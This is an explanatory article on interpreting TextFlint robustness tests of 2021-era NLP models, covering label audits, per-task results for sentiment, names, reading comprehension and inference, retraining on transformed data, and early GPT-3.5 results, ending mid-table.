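Hiding the label from readers is important because seeing "positive" next to an ambiguous review may well sway them to agree. For Chinese word segmentation, readers need to know both Chinese and the dataset's rules for dividing words.

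The number of items to check depends on the purpose. Fifty are enough to expose a bad rule. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance of seeing at least one wrong label among 50 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. But if none of the 50 has an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Estimating the error rate takes more reading. For a margin of error E at 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

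n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the expected share of wrong labels. If a team expects 10% and wants an estimate within five percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 items. At 30 seconds per item, two people checking every item would each need a little over an hour. For a transformation that produces only a couple of hundred items, as SwapAnt did on MultiNLI, reading them all is simpler.

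Suppose the team reads 140 items from a SwapSyn test and finds 14 wrong labels. The error rate is then 10%, give or take five points. Suppose also that the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 70%. Wrong labels affect the transformed score like this:

observed accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × b

In this formula, e is the share of wrong labels, a is the model's accuracy on items with correct labels, and b is how often its answer matches a wrong label. If b is zero, the assumption most favourable to the model, then a is 70% ÷ 0.9, or about 78%, and the real drop would be seven points rather than 15.

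The audit gives only an uncertain estimate of how many labels are wrong, so the size of the drop is uncertain too. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the drop would be about 11 points, and if 15% were wrong, it would be less than three. The team could conclude that the model probably has a weakness, but not how serious it is. Reading four times as many items would halve the margin of error and narrow the range for the drop to between five and nine points.

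Fixing the rule will often take less work. If most of the 14 errors come from one cause, such as opposites wrongly listed as synonyms, the team can remove those words, generate the test again and audit a new sample.

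## Reading the 2021 robustness results

For each transformation, a TextFlint report gives an original and a transformed score. How to interpret the difference depends on whether the labels are still correct after the edit and on what a model would score if it ignored the edit. Wang and colleagues' English results are good material for practicing this. They describe models from 2021 or earlier, most of them built for a single task, so they are not evidence about today's large language models.

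### What the three charts show

The bar chart has a row for every test, with the number of items and the scores before and after. The other two charts summarise those figures, and both can mislead.

In the second chart, the inner ring shows the linguistic groups and the outer ring shows the transformations in each group. In TextFlint's report code, the width of a slice depends on the number of items, and its colour depends on the transformed score. The colour scale runs from red to blue, with its midpoint at the model's average. A model that does badly on every test will therefore still have some blue slices, and the colours can't be used to compare two models. The colour also doesn't reflect the original score, so a fall from 70% to 65% looks worse than a fall from 95% to 75%.

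The radar chart gives each linguistic group a score out of 5:

group score = 5 × (1 − average relative drop of the transformations in the group)

Applying this formula to the published name-recognition results for BERT-base (the version that distinguishes capital letters) gives an odd picture.

| Group | Transformations | Relative drops (%) | Radar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | EntTypos, SwapLonger | 7.8, 13.3 | 4.47 |
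| Pragmatics | ConcatSent | 1.7 | 4.92 |
| Syntax | None | – | 5 |
| Paradigmatic relations | None | – | 5 |
| Other | OOV, CrossCategory | 24.8, 51.4 | 3.09 |

BERT gets the full score of 5 for syntax on the radar chart, although the paper puts BERT's two worst results, OOV and CrossCategory, in that group. The code lists "OOV/CrossCategory" as a single name, so neither transformation matches it and both end up under "Other". This leaves the syntax group with no tests, and the code gives any group with no tests a 5. Anyone who uses the chart should first check which groups contain tests.

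In the conference paper, a report shows that BERT's F1 on names fell noticeably under Ocr, Keyboard, Typos and SpellingError, so Wang and colleagues suggest putting a spelling corrector in front of the model. That is sensible, since all four tests misspell words. The corrector would also need testing on the original items, because it might change an unusual surname that the model had recognised.

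### Sentiment: models that barely noticed the edit

For aspect-based sentiment analysis, Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 847 restaurant items with clear opinion words from SemEval 2014, the benchmark behind the burger example. Three of the models are built on BERT, which was pretrained on a large amount of general text before being trained on reviews. The other seven are older kinds of neural network without that pretraining.

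| Transformation | Items | Average accuracy, all ten (%) | Seven older networks | Three BERT models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevTgt | 847 | 86.83 → 31.16 | 85.32 → 22.62 | 90.36 → 51.08 |
| RevNon | 582 | 87.78 → 67.73 | 86.47 → 72.39 | 90.84 → 56.86 |
| AddDiff | 847 | 86.83 → 66.55 | 85.32 → 63.05 | 90.36 → 74.77 |

(The group averages for AddDiff correct one apparent misprint. The original accuracy of a model called TD-LSTM appears as 84.42%, but on the same 847 items under RevTgt it is 86.42%, which also fits the printed average.)

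An accuracy of 31% is close to what guessing among three possible answers would give, and most of the older networks did worse. RevTgt swaps the correct answers "positive" and "negative", so a model that repeats its old answer is now wrong wherever it used to be right, except on neutral items. The plain LSTM, a type of network from 1997, originally got 15.58% of the items wrong. If it had ignored the edit, it could have scored at most 15.58% plus the share of items that were neutral and that it had answered correctly. It scored 19.30%. The most likely explanation is that it mostly gave the same answers after "tasty" became "terrible".

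Faulty labels can't explain much of this. TextFlint's code mislabels some neutral aspects, but the predictions of the best model, BERT+aspect, still matched 62.59% of the new labels. A model that interprets the sentence correctly must therefore be able to predict most of the labels.

The ranking reverses on RevNon, where the older networks lost 14 points on average and the BERT models lost 34. RevNon leaves the target's label the same, so a model that ignores the edit does well. Given the older networks' RevTgt results, their smaller loss here looks more like the same insensitivity to edits than like greater robustness. RevNon alone would suggest the opposite, so a test where the edit shouldn't change the answer is much more informative when paired with one where it should.

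Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise. Their evidence is the AddDiff test, where BERT+aspect fell from 90.32% to 81.58% and the plain LSTM fell from 84.42% to 44.63%. But on the same test, TD-LSTM, which has no BERT-style pretraining, scored 81.35%, and TNet, a 2018 network, scored 80.56%. BERT-base fell to 55.96%, below five of the seven older networks.

Perhaps it matters more whether the model is given the aspect it is being asked about. The name "BERT+aspect" suggests that BERT-base received only the sentence, in which case pretraining could not help it identify the added complaints as irrelevant. TD-LSTM is designed around the target. That can't be the whole explanation, since ATAE-LSTM also receives the aspect and fell to 44.39%. Still, BERT+aspect differs from the plain LSTM in both pretraining and access to the aspect, so comparing them doesn't isolate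 the effect of pretraining.

### Names: four informative tests and a puzzling one

CoNLL 2003 is a collection of news text in which annotators marked the names of people, organisations, places and miscellaneous entities. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on it, including two versions of BERT-base. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores on the transformed text.

| Transformation | Average F1 (%) | Drop (points) | Range after transformation |
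|---|---|---|---|
| ConcatSent | 91.07 → 89.45 | 1.62 | 86.88–90.73 |
| EntTypos | 91.81 → 82.69 | 9.12 | 74.32–86.78 |
| SwapLonger | 91.06 → 65.10 | 25.96 | 51.10–79.28 |
| OOV | 91.06 → 64.32 | 26.74 | 43.55–73.45 |
| CrossCategory | 91.06 → 44.28 | 46.78 | 41.33–47.19 |

ConcatSent had little effect on the models' performance. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to find a task's core defects with simple edits. The result also counts in the models' favour, because it means that an adjacent unrelated sentence rarely disrupts them.

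On SwapLonger, both versions of BERT lost 12.14 points, while the other eight models lost 29 on average. BERT had no such advantage on OOV, where Flair, a 2018 model that builds its representations from characters, lost the least (18.79 points, against 22.71 and 25.94 for the two BERTs). BERT's advantage therefore seems specific to long names rather than replaced names in general, which could help a team choose a model for text full of long organisation names.

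CrossCategory caused the biggest drop and tells the models apart least. All ten finish within six points of each other, whereas SwapLonger and OOV spread them over 28 and 30 points. It would be strange for a 2016 network and BERT to be equally good at using context, given how differently they handle other replaced names. Three explanations seem possible:

- All ten models learned from the same news text and share a weakness.
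- CrossCategory doesn't replace miscellaneous names, so every model keeps some credit for those.
- The test itself sets a limit, because many of the new labels don't match what a reader would conclude from the sentence.

The results for commercial services help to choose between them.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Wang and colleagues ran four of the same transformations on the name-recognition services of three companies. They scored only persons, places and organisations, because the services and the dataset use different categories. The three transformations that replace names share the same original F1 scores, but EntTypos has separate original scores.

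| Service | Original F1 (%) | CrossCategory | OOV | SwapLonger | EntTypos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 69.68 | 33.01 | 56.27 | 57.63 | 70.19 → 65.98 |
| Google | 59.14 | 28.30 | 48.53 | 53.40 | 62.41 → 50.87 |
| Microsoft | 82.69 | 43.37 | 60.18 | 52.51 | 83.42 → 78.47 |

Under CrossCategory, the three services and all ten research models kept between 47% and 52% of their original F1. The services had no miscellaneous names to rely on, so the second explanation can't apply to them. They were probably also trained on different data, which makes the first explanation less likely.

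TextFlint's code doesn't check whether a test sentence shows which type of name is meant. A model that relies on a name's usual meaning is marked wrong whether or not the context could have corrected it, and the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

Two checks would help explain the 47-point drop in F1. The first is to rescore the predictions while ignoring entity type. If F1 recovers to around 85%, the models are finding the names and disagreeing with the labels only about type. The second is a blind audit of the labels. If people also agree with only half of them, the drop is little evidence about the models. Until someone does these checks, the drop is weak support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that existing models can't cope with ambiguous names.

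The low original scores of Google and Amazon have a partly similar cause. Wang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen errors. Google often marked a name inside a longer name, which CoNLL 2003 doesn't label, so the scoring counted it as a mistake. Amazon was accurate on persons but confused places with organisations. *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems* (2023) also describes systems that follow different labelling standards, as well as outright errors. For example, Amazon's service split "Det Supt Rance", a police officer's rank and surname, into two people.

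A difference in standards lowers the original score, and it can also hide part of a drop, because a name already marked wrong in the original text can't lower the score further. This may partly explain why Google lost only 5.74 points on SwapLonger. Microsoft lost 30.18 points on the same test and fell from first place to last. That is a serious result for anyone with long names in their data, although it describes the service as it was in 2021.

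On spelling, Wang and colleagues call the services robust to slight errors. This fits Amazon and Microsoft, which lost four to five points. Google lost 11.54, more than the average research model. (The paper's footnotes also give Amazon's web address for Microsoft's service and Microsoft's for Amazon's. The rows of results are probably right, since the discussion of Amazon's low score matches them.)

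### Reading comprehension: the decoy sentence

SQuAD 1.0 consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. Exact match is the share of answers that agree with the answer key word for word. Unlike F1 for names, F1 here gives partial credit for shared words. If the key is "Leeds" and the model answers "in Leeds", precision is 50% because half of the model's words are in the key, and recall is 100% because the answer includes every word in the key. F1 is then 67%.

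| Transformation | Average exact match (%) | Average F1 (%) | Drop in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModifyPos | 75.31 → 74.42 | 83.65 → 82.57 | 1.08 |
| PerturbAnswer | 74.66 → 58.06 | 83.09 → 70.51 | 12.58 |
| AddSentDiverse | 74.63 → 28.25 | 83.07 → 32.53 | 50.54 |

Moving the answer to another part of the passage made almost no difference to the ten models, so they had not simply learned where answers tend to be. Adding a decoy sentence (AddSentDiverse) sharply lowered their F1 scores. Wang and colleagues discuss PerturbAnswer as the drastic case and don't comment on AddSentDiverse, which lowered F1 four times as much.

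The decoy also eliminated newer models' lead over older ones. On the original items, ALBERT, a 2019 relative of BERT, beat the 2017 model DrQA by 91.27% to 79.62%. With the decoy added, ALBERT scored 40.45% and DrQA 40.56%. BERT fell to 32.47%, below DrQA and FusionNet, another 2017-era model.

A user can check whether the added decoy sentences misled a model by counting how many of its wrong answers come from them. If most do, the remaining concern is whether some decoys actually answer the question.

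PerturbAnswer is harder to interpret. Exact match fell more than F1 (16.60 points against 12.58), so the models more often gave answers that overlapped with the answer key without matching it exactly. The models may have chosen slightly wrong boundaries in the reworded sentences, or the key may no longer quite fit the new wording.

### Inference: when every right answer is the same

For natural language inference, Wang and colleagues tested eight models on MultiNLI.

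| Transformation | Average accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Range after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwapAnt | 88.58 → 65.25 | 23.33 | 50.20–75.69 |
| AddSent | 87.12 → 61.52 | 25.60 | 53.59–79.11 |
| NumWord | 86.00 → 50.60 | 35.40 | 46.84–54.71 |
| Overlap | 71.56, no original | – | 62.67–78.09 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the NumWord drop to weak numerical reasoning. This is plausible but hard to confirm with this test, because NumWord's intended label is always "contradiction". A program that always gave that answer would score 100% without processing the numbers, while a model that often answers "neutral" would score poorly even if it detected every change. The original items presumably had a mixture of labels, so the two scores being compared come from sets with different right answers.

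A fairer comparison would use the model's original accuracy on contradictions alone. A second test, which changes the number in both sentences to the same new value, would also help, since the answer should normally stay the same. A model that understands numbers should pass both tests, while one that merely tends to answer "contradiction" would fail the second.

The NumWord scores, like those for CrossCategory, are close together, with all eight models within eight points of each other. The printed percentages are consistent with a test set of 775 pairs, which would give each score a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. ALBERT-xxlarge had the highest original accuracy, 89.03%, and the lowest transformed accuracy, 46.84%. Some of that drop may come from incorrect labels, such as those for pairs with "more than".

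Wang and colleagues also report that newer pretrained models such as XLNet did better than BERT. This is true for SwapAnt, AddSent and Overlap at both model sizes, and on SwapAnt the smaller XLNet beat the smaller BERT by 15 points. But on NumWord, both sizes of XLNet did slightly worse than the corresponding BERT.

Overlap has no original score, so the obvious comparison for its 71.56% is the share of the most common label, which the paper doesn't report. That score is well above guessing if half of the pairs are entailments, but if three-quarters share a label, a model could score higher by always giving that label.

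### Did BERT lose more than half of its accuracy?

Both papers say in their introductions that BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on tasks such as aspect-based sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and inference. The printed results support this for one or two of the three tasks, depending on what "50%" means. The table shows the largest printed drop for any version of BERT on each task, and a separate row shows two inference transformations combined.

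| Task | Transformation | Score (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | RevTgt | 90.44 → 37.17 | 53.27 | 58.9 |
| Names | CrossCategory | 91.42 → 44.42 | 47.00 | 51.4 |
| Inference | NumWord | 82.97 → 49.16 | 33.81 | 40.8 |
| Inference | NumWord and SwapSyn together | 82.97 → 44.26 | 38.71 | 46.7 |

BERT's score fell by more than 50 percentage points only on sentiment classification. One version of BERT also lost more than 50% of its original score on named entity recognition, but that score is F1, not accuracy, and the other version lost 47.8%. On natural language inference, BERT lost less than half of its accuracy even with two transformations at once, and no other model in the printed results lost half either. There may be larger inference drops among the results published only on the project's website.

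The two cases that do pass also have problems. The sentiment figure is for BERT-base, which probably wasn't given the target aspect. On the same test, BERT+aspect lost 27.73 points, or 31% of its accuracy. The figure for names comes from CrossCategory, whose labels are in doubt.

Reading comprehension would have been a stronger example. AddSentDiverse lowered BERT's exact match from 79.25% to 27.93%, a drop of more than 50% whether measured in percentage points or relative to the original score. If the claim had named reading comprehension instead of inference, it would have held for all three tasks in relative terms.

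The long paper calls most of the experimental models "almost unusable in real scenarios". The conference version says only that their robustness needs to be improved. That is much closer to what the results support, because these tests alter so much of the text.

### Are two transformations worse than the sum of their parts?

Wang and colleagues also combined a task-specific transformation with a universal one, pairing OOV with SpellingError for name recognition and NumWord with SwapSyn for inference. They report that the combination can lower a model's score by more than the sum of the two separate drops. For example, TENER, a 2019 model for recognising names, appears to lose 20.18 points under OOV, 11.03 under SpellingError and 45.56 under both.

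The first of those numbers belongs to another model. In the main results for named entity recognition, TENER falls from 91.35% to 55.67% under OOV. In the results for combinations, TENER's row gives Pooled-Flair's figures, 91.88% and 71.70%. Seven of the ten rows in that column contain another model's OOV scores. The main results are almost certainly correct, because TENER's original F1 there stays close to 91.35% on other tests of the same data, and its original score for SpellingError is 91.33%.

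| TENER's drop in F1 (points) | As published | With TENER's own OOV score |
|---|---|---|
| OOV | 20.18 | 35.68 |
| SpellingError | 11.03 | 11.03 |
| Sum of the two | 31.21 | 46.71 |
| Both together | 45.56 | 45.56 |

With the correct figure, the combined drop is slightly smaller than the sum, so the example fails. The same is true of the other nine models when each model's own OOV score is used.

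Adding the two separate drops can overstate the loss to expect from the combination, because a name missed under both transformations is counted twice. Multiplying the shares of F1 that remain gives a better estimate. TENER kept 60.9% of its F1 under OOV and 87.9% under SpellingError. If the two effects were independent, it would keep about 54% under both, or an F1 of 48.8%. It scored 45.48%. By this rough measure, TENER is the only one of the ten models that loses slightly more than expected from the combination. A single case with a gap of three points isn't much evidence of a general pattern.

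In natural language inference, NumWord alone lowered the models' scores by 35.40 points on average, and SwapSyn alone lowered them by 6.49. Only RoBERTa-large dropped more with the two combined (41.55 points) than the sum of its separate drops (39.33), and that difference is within the margin of error for 775 pairs. RoBERTa-large and RoBERTa-base have the same combined score, 47.10%, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

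These results show other signs of haste. Elmo and Flair have identical combined scores for names, to the second decimal place, before and after transformation. The printed averages after both transformations are 58.71% for names and 48.28% for inference, but the rows average 59.10% and 47.11%. None of this undermines the conclusion that combining two transformations usually makes a harder test. In inference, combining them added about 3.5 points to the drop from NumWord. A team with limited time would learn more from running a different single transformation than from combining two.

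### Rules for reporting a result

A robustness result should include both the original and the transformed score, measured on the same items. "Accuracy fell by 30 points" could mean a fall from 95% to 65% or from 60% to 30%, which call for different decisions. It often helps to include the score of a program that repeats its original answers or always gives the most common one. For example, LSTM's 19.30% on RevTgt is close to what a model would get by ignoring the edit, which isn't clear from the score alone.

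A drop in score can be reported in points or relative to the original score. Both measures are valid, but they can give different impressions, so it helps to specify which one is used. Under CrossCategory, Google's service lost 31 points and the average research model lost 47, which makes Google look more robust. Relative to their original scores, however, they lost almost the same share, 52% and 51%.

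Scores are more useful when reported with the number of items, because the margin of error depends on it. RevNon had 582 items, so a model scoring 60% has a margin of about four points either way. That is too wide to rank BERT+aspect (57.04%) and LCF-BERT (61.09%) with confidence from their scores alone. Because both models answered the same items, a better comparison counts the items that only one of them got right. The same method works for comparing a single model's answers before and after a transformation. It distinguishes a model that loses 10 correct answers and gains none from one that loses 60 and gains 50, even though their scores drop by the same amount.

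Drops from unlike transformations are better listed separately than averaged, because the average depends on which tests are included. Cased BERT-base lost 18.1 points on average over the five named-entity tests, but the average is 22.3 without ConcatSent and 10.9 without CrossCategory. Listing the five drops takes one more line and shows that BERT handles neighbouring sentences well, misspelled and long names fairly well, and unfamiliar names badly.

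## Retraining a model on transformed data

TextFlint can transform training data as well as test data. A user who has found a weakness can run the relevant transformations on the training set, add the results to the original data and retrain the model. Wang and colleagues call this adversarial training and offer it as a way to fix the defects identified in a robustness report.

For example, RevTgt adds "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" to the training set alongside the original "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries". The two sentences have opposite labels, but the fries are crispy in both. The fries therefore no longer help to predict the label, and the model has to use the word that describes the burgers.

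But the rewritten items also share features unrelated to the weakness. In Xing and colleagues' version, AddDiff always puts the new opinions at the end of the review, so a model could learn to ignore the ends of reviews. That would raise its AddDiff score without helping it on real text. Retraining also teaches the model any wrong labels in the rewritten items. For example, RevTgt can change a review to call the food "extraordinary" but leave the food labelled "neutral".

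### Learning the rule instead of the task

In the classic example, from reading comprehension, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used a rule called AddSent, which adds a decoy sentence with a fake answer to the end of a passage. This rule is different from TextFlint's inference transformation of the same name. Training a model called BiDAF on both the original data and passages with decoys raised its F1 on decoy passages from 34.8% to 70.4% and lowered its F1 on ordinary passages by less than a point.

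Jia and Liang then moved the decoy to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2%, only five points more than a model that had never seen a decoy. They concluded that it had learned only to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) introduced AddSentDiverse to fix this. It puts the decoy at a random place in the passage and draws the fake answer from all the training answers of the same type. TextFlint uses AddSentDiverse to test models, but Wang and Bansal designed it to produce training data. They made passages with decoys 20% of the training set and measured F1 on several kinds of test.

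| Training data | No decoy | Decoy at the end | Decoy at a random place | Decoy at the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

AddSent is slightly better on the tests with no decoy or with a decoy at the end, but AddSentDiverse is much better on the other two. Every decoy in the table is a sentence built to resemble the question, so the results don't show whether the model would cope with a different kind of change, such as a reworded answer.

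### A classifier that improved without knowing the question

Xing and colleagues had already retrained models with RevTgt, RevNon and AddDiff in 2020. By their strict measure, which requires a correct answer on every version of a review, BERT's score on restaurant reviews rose from 54.82% to 74.82%, and all nine models improved.

One of the nine was the aspect-blind classifier, whose score rose from 10.89% to 45.80%. Some of that could be real improvement, for instance in handling "not" in reviews with a single aspect. But AddDiff applies to every review in the test set, so the classifier must have got at least 45.80% of the AddDiff versions right, compared with 30.89% before. It had no way to identify the added opinions as being about a different aspect, so it most likely learned to give less weight to phrases added at the end.

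Xing and colleagues also trained the models on MAMS, a collection of real restaurant reviews in which every sentence has aspects with different sentiments. This raised BERT's score on the same test to 62.77%, a smaller gain than retraining on the generated data gave. They suggest that the generated data cover the possible changes more fully than natural data can. That may partly explain the difference, but MAMS raised the blind classifier's score by only two points, to 12.95%. The gain from MAMS, though smaller, seems to have owed much less to the quirks of the rewriting rules.

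### TextFlint's before-and-after table

Wang and colleagues retrained their ten restaurant models on data from the same three transformations, then tested them on those transformations. They write that performance "significantly improved" on all three but report no statistical test. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining.

| Model | RevTgt (%) | RevNon (%) | AddDiff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
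| LSTM | 24.91 → 21.27 | 69.07 → 76.80 | 48.76 → 78.98 |
| TD-LSTM | 16.64 → 52.42 | 80.07 → 75.08 | 77.09 → 85.12 |
| ATAE-LSTM | 19.95 → 45.93 | 62.02 → 51.72 | 53.48 → 78.04 |
| MemNet | 18.18 → 16.76 | 78.87 → 78.52 | 65.40 → 76.27 |
| IAN | 19.13 → 17.00 | 76.12 → 80.41 | 59.50 → 76.15 |
| TNet | 23.25 → 53.95 | 79.04 → 64.26 | 83.83 → 85.01 |
| MGAN | 14.99 → 76.26 | 69.42 → 14.09 | 66.94 → 16.76 |
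| BERT-base | 38.02 → 16.76 | 53.61 → 78.52 | 59.03 → 76.26 |
| BERT+aspect | 64.93 → 72.61 | 56.70 → 72.50 | 78.39 → 92.21 |
| LCF-BERT | 59.91 → 76.74 | 57.39 → 69.93 | 58.91 → 76.74 |
| Printed average | 29.99 → 44.97 | 68.23 → 72.96 | 65.13 → 74.16 |
| Average of the rows | 29.99 → 44.97 | 68.23 → 66.18 | 65.13 → 74.15 |

The averages for RevTgt and AddDiff are right, but the RevNon average after retraining is wrong. The ten rows average 66.18%, not 72.96%, so accuracy on RevNon fell by two points instead of rising by nearly five. The PDF and the web version of Wang and colleagues' paper print the same figures in every row, so this isn't a fault in one copy.

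The macro-F1 scores don't show an improvement on RevNon either. The printed average falls from 49.99% to 38.30%. The starting figure is wrong, but the average calculated from the rows, 43.40%, is still higher than 38.30%. On RevTgt, the printed macro-F1 average rises by 13 points, from 14.96% to 28.13%. The starting average calculated from the rows is 23.20%, so the gain is about five points.

Individual models' results also differed widely from the averages. On RevTgt, accuracy fell for four of the ten models, and BERT-base lost more than half of its score. On RevNon, accuracy rose for five models and fell for five. Only BERT+aspect and LCF-BERT improved on every test by both measures, but someone seems to have copied LCF-BERT's RevTgt results into the AddDiff column. Both macro-F1 scores and the final accuracy are the same for the two tests. The starting accuracies are 58.91% and 59.91%,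 but no whole number of correct answers out of 847 gives 59.91%, so that is probably a misprint for 58.91%.

### Three models that always gave the same answer

The figure 16.76% appears in the table for three different models. Models that give the same answer to every item would produce this kind of repetition, and macro-F1 could be used to check for that.

Suppose a model always gives one of the three possible answers, and this is correct for a share p of the items. For that class, precision is p, because a share p of its answers are right, and recall is 1, because it finds every item in the class. The F1 for the class is therefore 2p/(1 + p). The model never gives the other two answers, so their F1 scores are zero. Averaging over the three classes gives:

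macro-F1 = (2p / (1 + p)) / 3

For p = 0.1676, the formula gives (0.3352 ÷ 1.1676) ÷ 3 = 0.0957, or 9.57%, which matches the macro-F1 printed for BERT-base on RevTgt. The scores for BERT-base, MemNet and MGAN fit the formula on all three tests.

| Model and constant answer | Test | Items right | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 from the formula (%) | Printed macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and MemNet, "positive" | RevTgt | 142 of 847 | 16.77 | 9.57 | 9.57 |
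| BERT-base and MemNet, "positive" | RevNon | 457 of 582 | 78.52 | 29.32 | 29.32 |
| BERT-base and MemNet, "positive" | AddDiff | 646 of 847 | 76.27 | 28.85 | 28.84 and 28.85 |
| MGAN, "negative" | RevTgt | 646 of 847 | 76.27 | 28.85 | 28.84 |
| MGAN, "negative" | RevNon | 82 of 582 | 14.09 | 8.23 | 8.23 |
| MGAN, "negative" | AddDiff | 142 of 847 | 16.77 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

The remaining differences of 0.01 are rounding. The paper doesn't print the predictions, but the pattern also fits models that always give the same answer. Most of the original labels are "positive" and RevTgt reverses them, so always answering "positive" does well on RevNon and AddDiff and badly on RevTgt, while always answering "negative" does the opposite. IAN came close to a constant answer too, with 144 items right on RevTgt and 645 on AddDiff.

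The largest gain on RevTgt, MGAN's 61 points, came from a model that had stopped distinguishing between reviews. That gain accounts for about six points of the 15-point rise in the average. The largest gain on RevNon, BERT-base's 25 points, has the same cause.

The most likely cause is that training failed for these three models, perhaps because of unsuitable settings, since MemNet and BERT both improved when Xing and colleagues retrained them with the same three rules. Wang and colleagues don't report their settings. Among the other seven models, average accuracy rose by about 16 points on both RevTgt and AddDiff, and by 1.5 points on RevNon. These gains are probably closer to what retraining does when it works, but they are a generous estimate because they leave out the three models out of ten that failed.

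Constant answers are also a useful baseline for the models that did learn something. Always answering "negative" gets 76.27% accuracy on RevTgt, higher than BERT+aspect's 72.61%. But BERT+aspect has a macro-F1 of 51.71%, against 28.85% for the constant answer, so it is clearly distinguishing between the classes.

### What a sound retraining experiment needs

The easiest safeguard is to score the retrained model on the original test items, but Wang and colleagues don't report that score. BERT-base originally got about 90% of the 847 items right, and always answering "positive" would get 76%. Either that 14-point drop or a count of how often the model gives each answer would have exposed the problem.

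At least one transformation should also stay out of training. A team could train on RevTgt and RevNon and test on AddDiff, then rotate which one it leaves out. Unaltered text is an even better test because it has no trace of any transformation rule. The 122 original restaurant items in which the target's sentiment differs from that of every other aspect would work, although a score near 64% on so few items has a margin of error of about 8.5 points.

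Several training runs are necessary because a single run can be unlucky. Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that results vary considerably between runs. Before retraining, MGAN scores 14.99% on RevTgt in this experiment and 26.10% in the main results, apparently on the same 847 items. If two ordinary runs can differ by 11 points, a gain of five or ten points from one run isn't convincing. The average and spread over five runs, including any collapsed runs, would be far more informative.

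A fair comparison also needs a control model that gets the same extra training on ordinary data, as an experiment on code-writing models shows. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, altered programming instructions with typing errors, synonyms, changes of tense and similar edits. They fine-tuned six models (one a copy of another at a different numerical precision) on clean or altered instructions. The table gives the average share of problems that a model's first program solved.

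| Training | Clean instructions (%) | Altered instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning on clean instructions | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuning on altered instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 |

The score on altered instructions rose by more than 20 points after training on altered instructions, but the middle row shows that nearly all of that gain came from fine-tuning itself. The altered data added half a point, which is less than one problem on a test of 161, and lowered the score on clean instructions by a point.

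Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training on altered data makes the models more robust, because they measure robustness by the relative drop in score from clean to altered instructions. That drop averaged 12.8% after fine-tuning on clean data and 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered data. But a relative drop can shrink because the clean score has fallen. StarCoderBase-1B, one of the smaller models, solved slightly fewer problems with both clean and altered instructions after training on altered data, yet still counted as more robust. CodeLlama-7B did improve on altered instructions, with its score rising from 25.4% to 29.3%.

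Their study also includes some checks missing from TextFlint's. They report scores on clean instructions, found only minor variation across five random seeds, and tested some models on kinds of edit left out of training. After training on word changes, StarCoderBase-1B solved 14.5% of problems with character errors, almost the same as the 14.3% it solved after training on clean data. Training on a mixture of edits raised that to 16.6%, but the mixture included character errors.

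### Repairing the text instead of the model

Another option is to clean up the model's input instead of retraining the model. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, did this with two models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They damaged the instructions for three classification tasks and had a language model restore them before the task. Without fine-tuning, this model reduced the relative loss of accuracy by 44% on average, working in up to five passes. A version fine-tuned on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts reduced it by 59%.

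With replaced words, the remaining loss was 7.2% for the fine-tuned version and 12.5% for the version without fine-tuning, but with character errors the fine-tuned version did worse, at 3.0% against 1.5%. Some of the training pairs came from PromptBench, a robustness benchmark that also supplied the test instructions, so familiarity may have helped the fine-tuned version.

Cleaning the input made almost no difference when the instructions were already clean, so it is worth trying before retraining a model that fails on typing errors. It can't fix the weakness that RevTgt exposes, because "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" contains no errors to correct.

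## Applying the transformations to large language models

Each model in the 2021 tests was trained for one task on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model can attempt the same task from a prompt, which contains a written instruction, the test item and sometimes a few solved examples. TextFlint's transformations still work because they change only the test item. But the score also depends on the wording of the prompt, on how a program reads the model's free-text reply, and on whether the test set was in the model's training data.

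### The GPT-3.5 study

In March 2023, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University (a different team from the one that built RobTest) ran TextFlint's transformations on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and two predecessors. They used 21 datasets covering nine tasks, with a total of 115,715 items. For each dataset, they chose the three best-performing prompts and ran them with zero, one and three solved examples.

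The study's figure of 66 transformations counts every pairing of a transformation with a dataset in its results tables. Counting each transformation once per task gives 40. The 115,715 items are the originals, and about 15,600 of them belong to five datasets that have no results for transformed items.

Choosing the best prompts is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether the team chose them using the test items themselves. If so, the original scores are slightly too high and the drops slightly too large.

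The wording of the prompt mattered a lot in some tests. On restaurant reviews with AddDiff, which appends opinions about other aspects, text-davinci-003's average accuracy without examples fell from 89.45% to 55.25%, and the standard deviation of the transformed score across the three prompts was 20 points. Accuracy may have fallen sharply on one prompt or declined on all three. Readers can't tell which, because the tables give the average and standard deviation for each set of items but not the drop for each prompt.

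### A decoy sentence in SQuAD

The most favourable result for GPT-3.5 is on SQuAD 1.1, with the AddSentDiverse transformation that puts a misleading sentence into the passage.

| Model | Original F1 (%) | F1 with decoy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
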